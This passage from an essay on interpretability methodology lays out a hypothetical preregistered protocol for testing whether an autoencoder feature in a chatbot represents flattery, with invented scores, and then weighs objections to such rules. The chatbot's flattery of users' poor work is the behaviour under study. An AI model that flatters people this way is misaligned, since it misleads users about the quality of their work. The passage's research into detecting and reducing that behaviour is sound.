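1. **Explore freely.** She looks at as many features as she likes on an exploration set of 2,000 texts. She keeps a log, and doesn't use these texts again as evidence. She ends with a rule that a program can follow, such as choosing the feature that best separates the flattering texts from the others.

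2. **Freeze the definition.** She defines flattery as praise that is addressed to the person who did some work and that the work doesn't deserve. She registers this definition, the feature, the exact versions of the chatbot and autoencoder, and how active the feature must be to count as "on".

3. **Get fresh inputs.** A colleague prepares several thousand texts from sources she hasn't used and keeps them secret. After she registers her plan, a public random number selects 400 of them. In 200, someone flatters the author of a poor piece of work. In 100, someone gives similar praise to the author of a good piece. The last 100 contain undeserved praise of somebody who isn't being addressed. People who can't see the feature's activity check the labels.

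4. **Run the comparisons.** She makes 20 copies of the chatbot with random weights, trains an autoencoder on each and applies her selection rule. If the original feature beats all 20 on the new texts, the Monte Carlo test gives p = .048. She also checks whether simply counting words such as "brilliant" would do as well.

5. **Run a small multiverse.** She uses the original autoencoder and two retrained ones, with a registered rule for finding the matching feature in each. She measures the feature's activity in two ways and uses two cut-offs for "on". This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 specifications, and she reports them all.

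6. **Change the feature.** She asks the chatbot for feedback on several hundred mediocre essays, with and without the feature. People who don't know which version they are reading judge whether each reply is flattering. She repeats this with 20 comparison features that are active about as often.

Before seeing any of these results, she states that the claim will fail if any of the following happens:

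- the feature classifies fewer than 80% of the new texts correctly
- the word count or any of the random networks does at least as well
- fewer than 10 of the 12 specifications reach 75%
- removing the feature reduces the proportion of flattering replies by less than 10 percentage points, or by no more than removing one of the comparison features does.

The null models require the most compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several kinds of null model take no more compute than one run of the network, but here the researcher also has to train an autoencoder on each. She could try the protocol on a small chatbot first.

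All the scores here are invented. Suppose the feature is on for 176 of the 200 flattering texts, 20 of the 100 with deserved praise, and 12 of the 100 that praise somebody else. It therefore classifies 344 of the 400 texts correctly, or 86%. The word count gets 55%, and the best random network gets 64%. Eleven of the 12 specifications reach 75%. Removing the feature cuts flattering replies from 40% to 22%, while removing a comparison feature never cuts them by more than 4 points.

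These scores would confirm the claim, at least for this chatbot and these kinds of text. She should still look at the 24 flattering texts that the feature missed. Lan and colleagues warn that a feature can seem to represent a concept but fail to respond to some examples of it, because a more specific feature responds to them instead. If most of the missed texts flatter people about their cooking, for instance, she should narrow her claim.

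Now suppose the feature is on for 190 of the flattering texts, 80 of the texts with deserved praise, and 20 of those that praise somebody else. Its accuracy is 72.5%, so the claim fails. The feature still beats the word count and every random network, which suggests it reflects something the chatbot learned. But it responds to praise addressed to the author, whether or not the work deserves it. She might have missed this on her exploration set if most of the texts without flattery contained no praise.

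The claim could also fail at the last step. If the feature classifies 86% of the texts correctly but removing it cuts flattering replies only from 40% to 38%, she has found a good detector of flattery but hasn't shown that it affects what the chatbot writes. She also can't conclude that the chatbot never uses it, because other features might have compensated for its removal. She should report that the original claim failed and that the narrower claim about detection passed.

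### Would rules stifle exploration?

Some of the most useful findings in interpretability were surprises, such as the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. A researcher who had to register every experiment might never run the odd ones that lead to such discoveries.

Defenders of these reforms mostly agree that exploratory research should remain unrestricted. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its recommendations, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* asks only that researchers label it. Researchers can also register a plan in stages. For example, they might state in advance that they will switch to easier questions if the model answers fewer than 20% of the questions correctly in a pilot.

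Reviewers may still treat work labelled "exploratory" as weak. The label would be fairer if journals and conferences published good exploratory work on its own terms. Researchers could then reserve the full protocol for claims that other people will rely on, such as a company's claim that it has removed a dangerous behaviour.

### Do checklists give false assurance?

A study can follow every rule and still mislead readers who check only whether its registered predictions passed. Mahale registered a prediction that claims about circuits would differ more often than the circuits' actual behaviour did. The gap was 33 percentage points, well above the registered threshold of 10. But Mahale also reported that when circuits of the same size were compared, the gap fell below 10 points at six of the ten sizes.

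Strict rules can also reject true claims. If a real flattery feature had an independent 90% chance of meeting each of the protocol's four conditions, it would meet all four only 66% of the time. Readers should look at the score for each condition as well as the verdict.

A short list of minimum requirements, like the one Lan and colleagues want, is probably most useful for catching omissions, such as a missing comparison with random networks. Someone who understands the subject still has to judge whether the researchers chose the right comparison.

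### Is usefulness a good enough test?

An engineer may care only whether removing the feature makes the chatbot less flattering. If it does, she might see no need for null models or a multiverse analysis.

If she claims only that the change works, she can skip much of the protocol, such as showing that the feature represents flattery or that it would reappear in another autoencoder. But she still has to define "works". Lan and colleagues make this point about steering a model's behaviour, where researchers can judge success subjectively or use a benchmark that doesn't resemble real use.

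Suppose removing the feature halves the chatbot's flattery but also stops it from praising good essays. Whether this counts as a success depends on what the engineer wanted, and after seeing the results she could easily decide that it does. She should choose her measures of flattery and deserved praise beforehand, test them on requests from real users, and compare the change with a simpler one, such as instructing the chatbot not to flatter.
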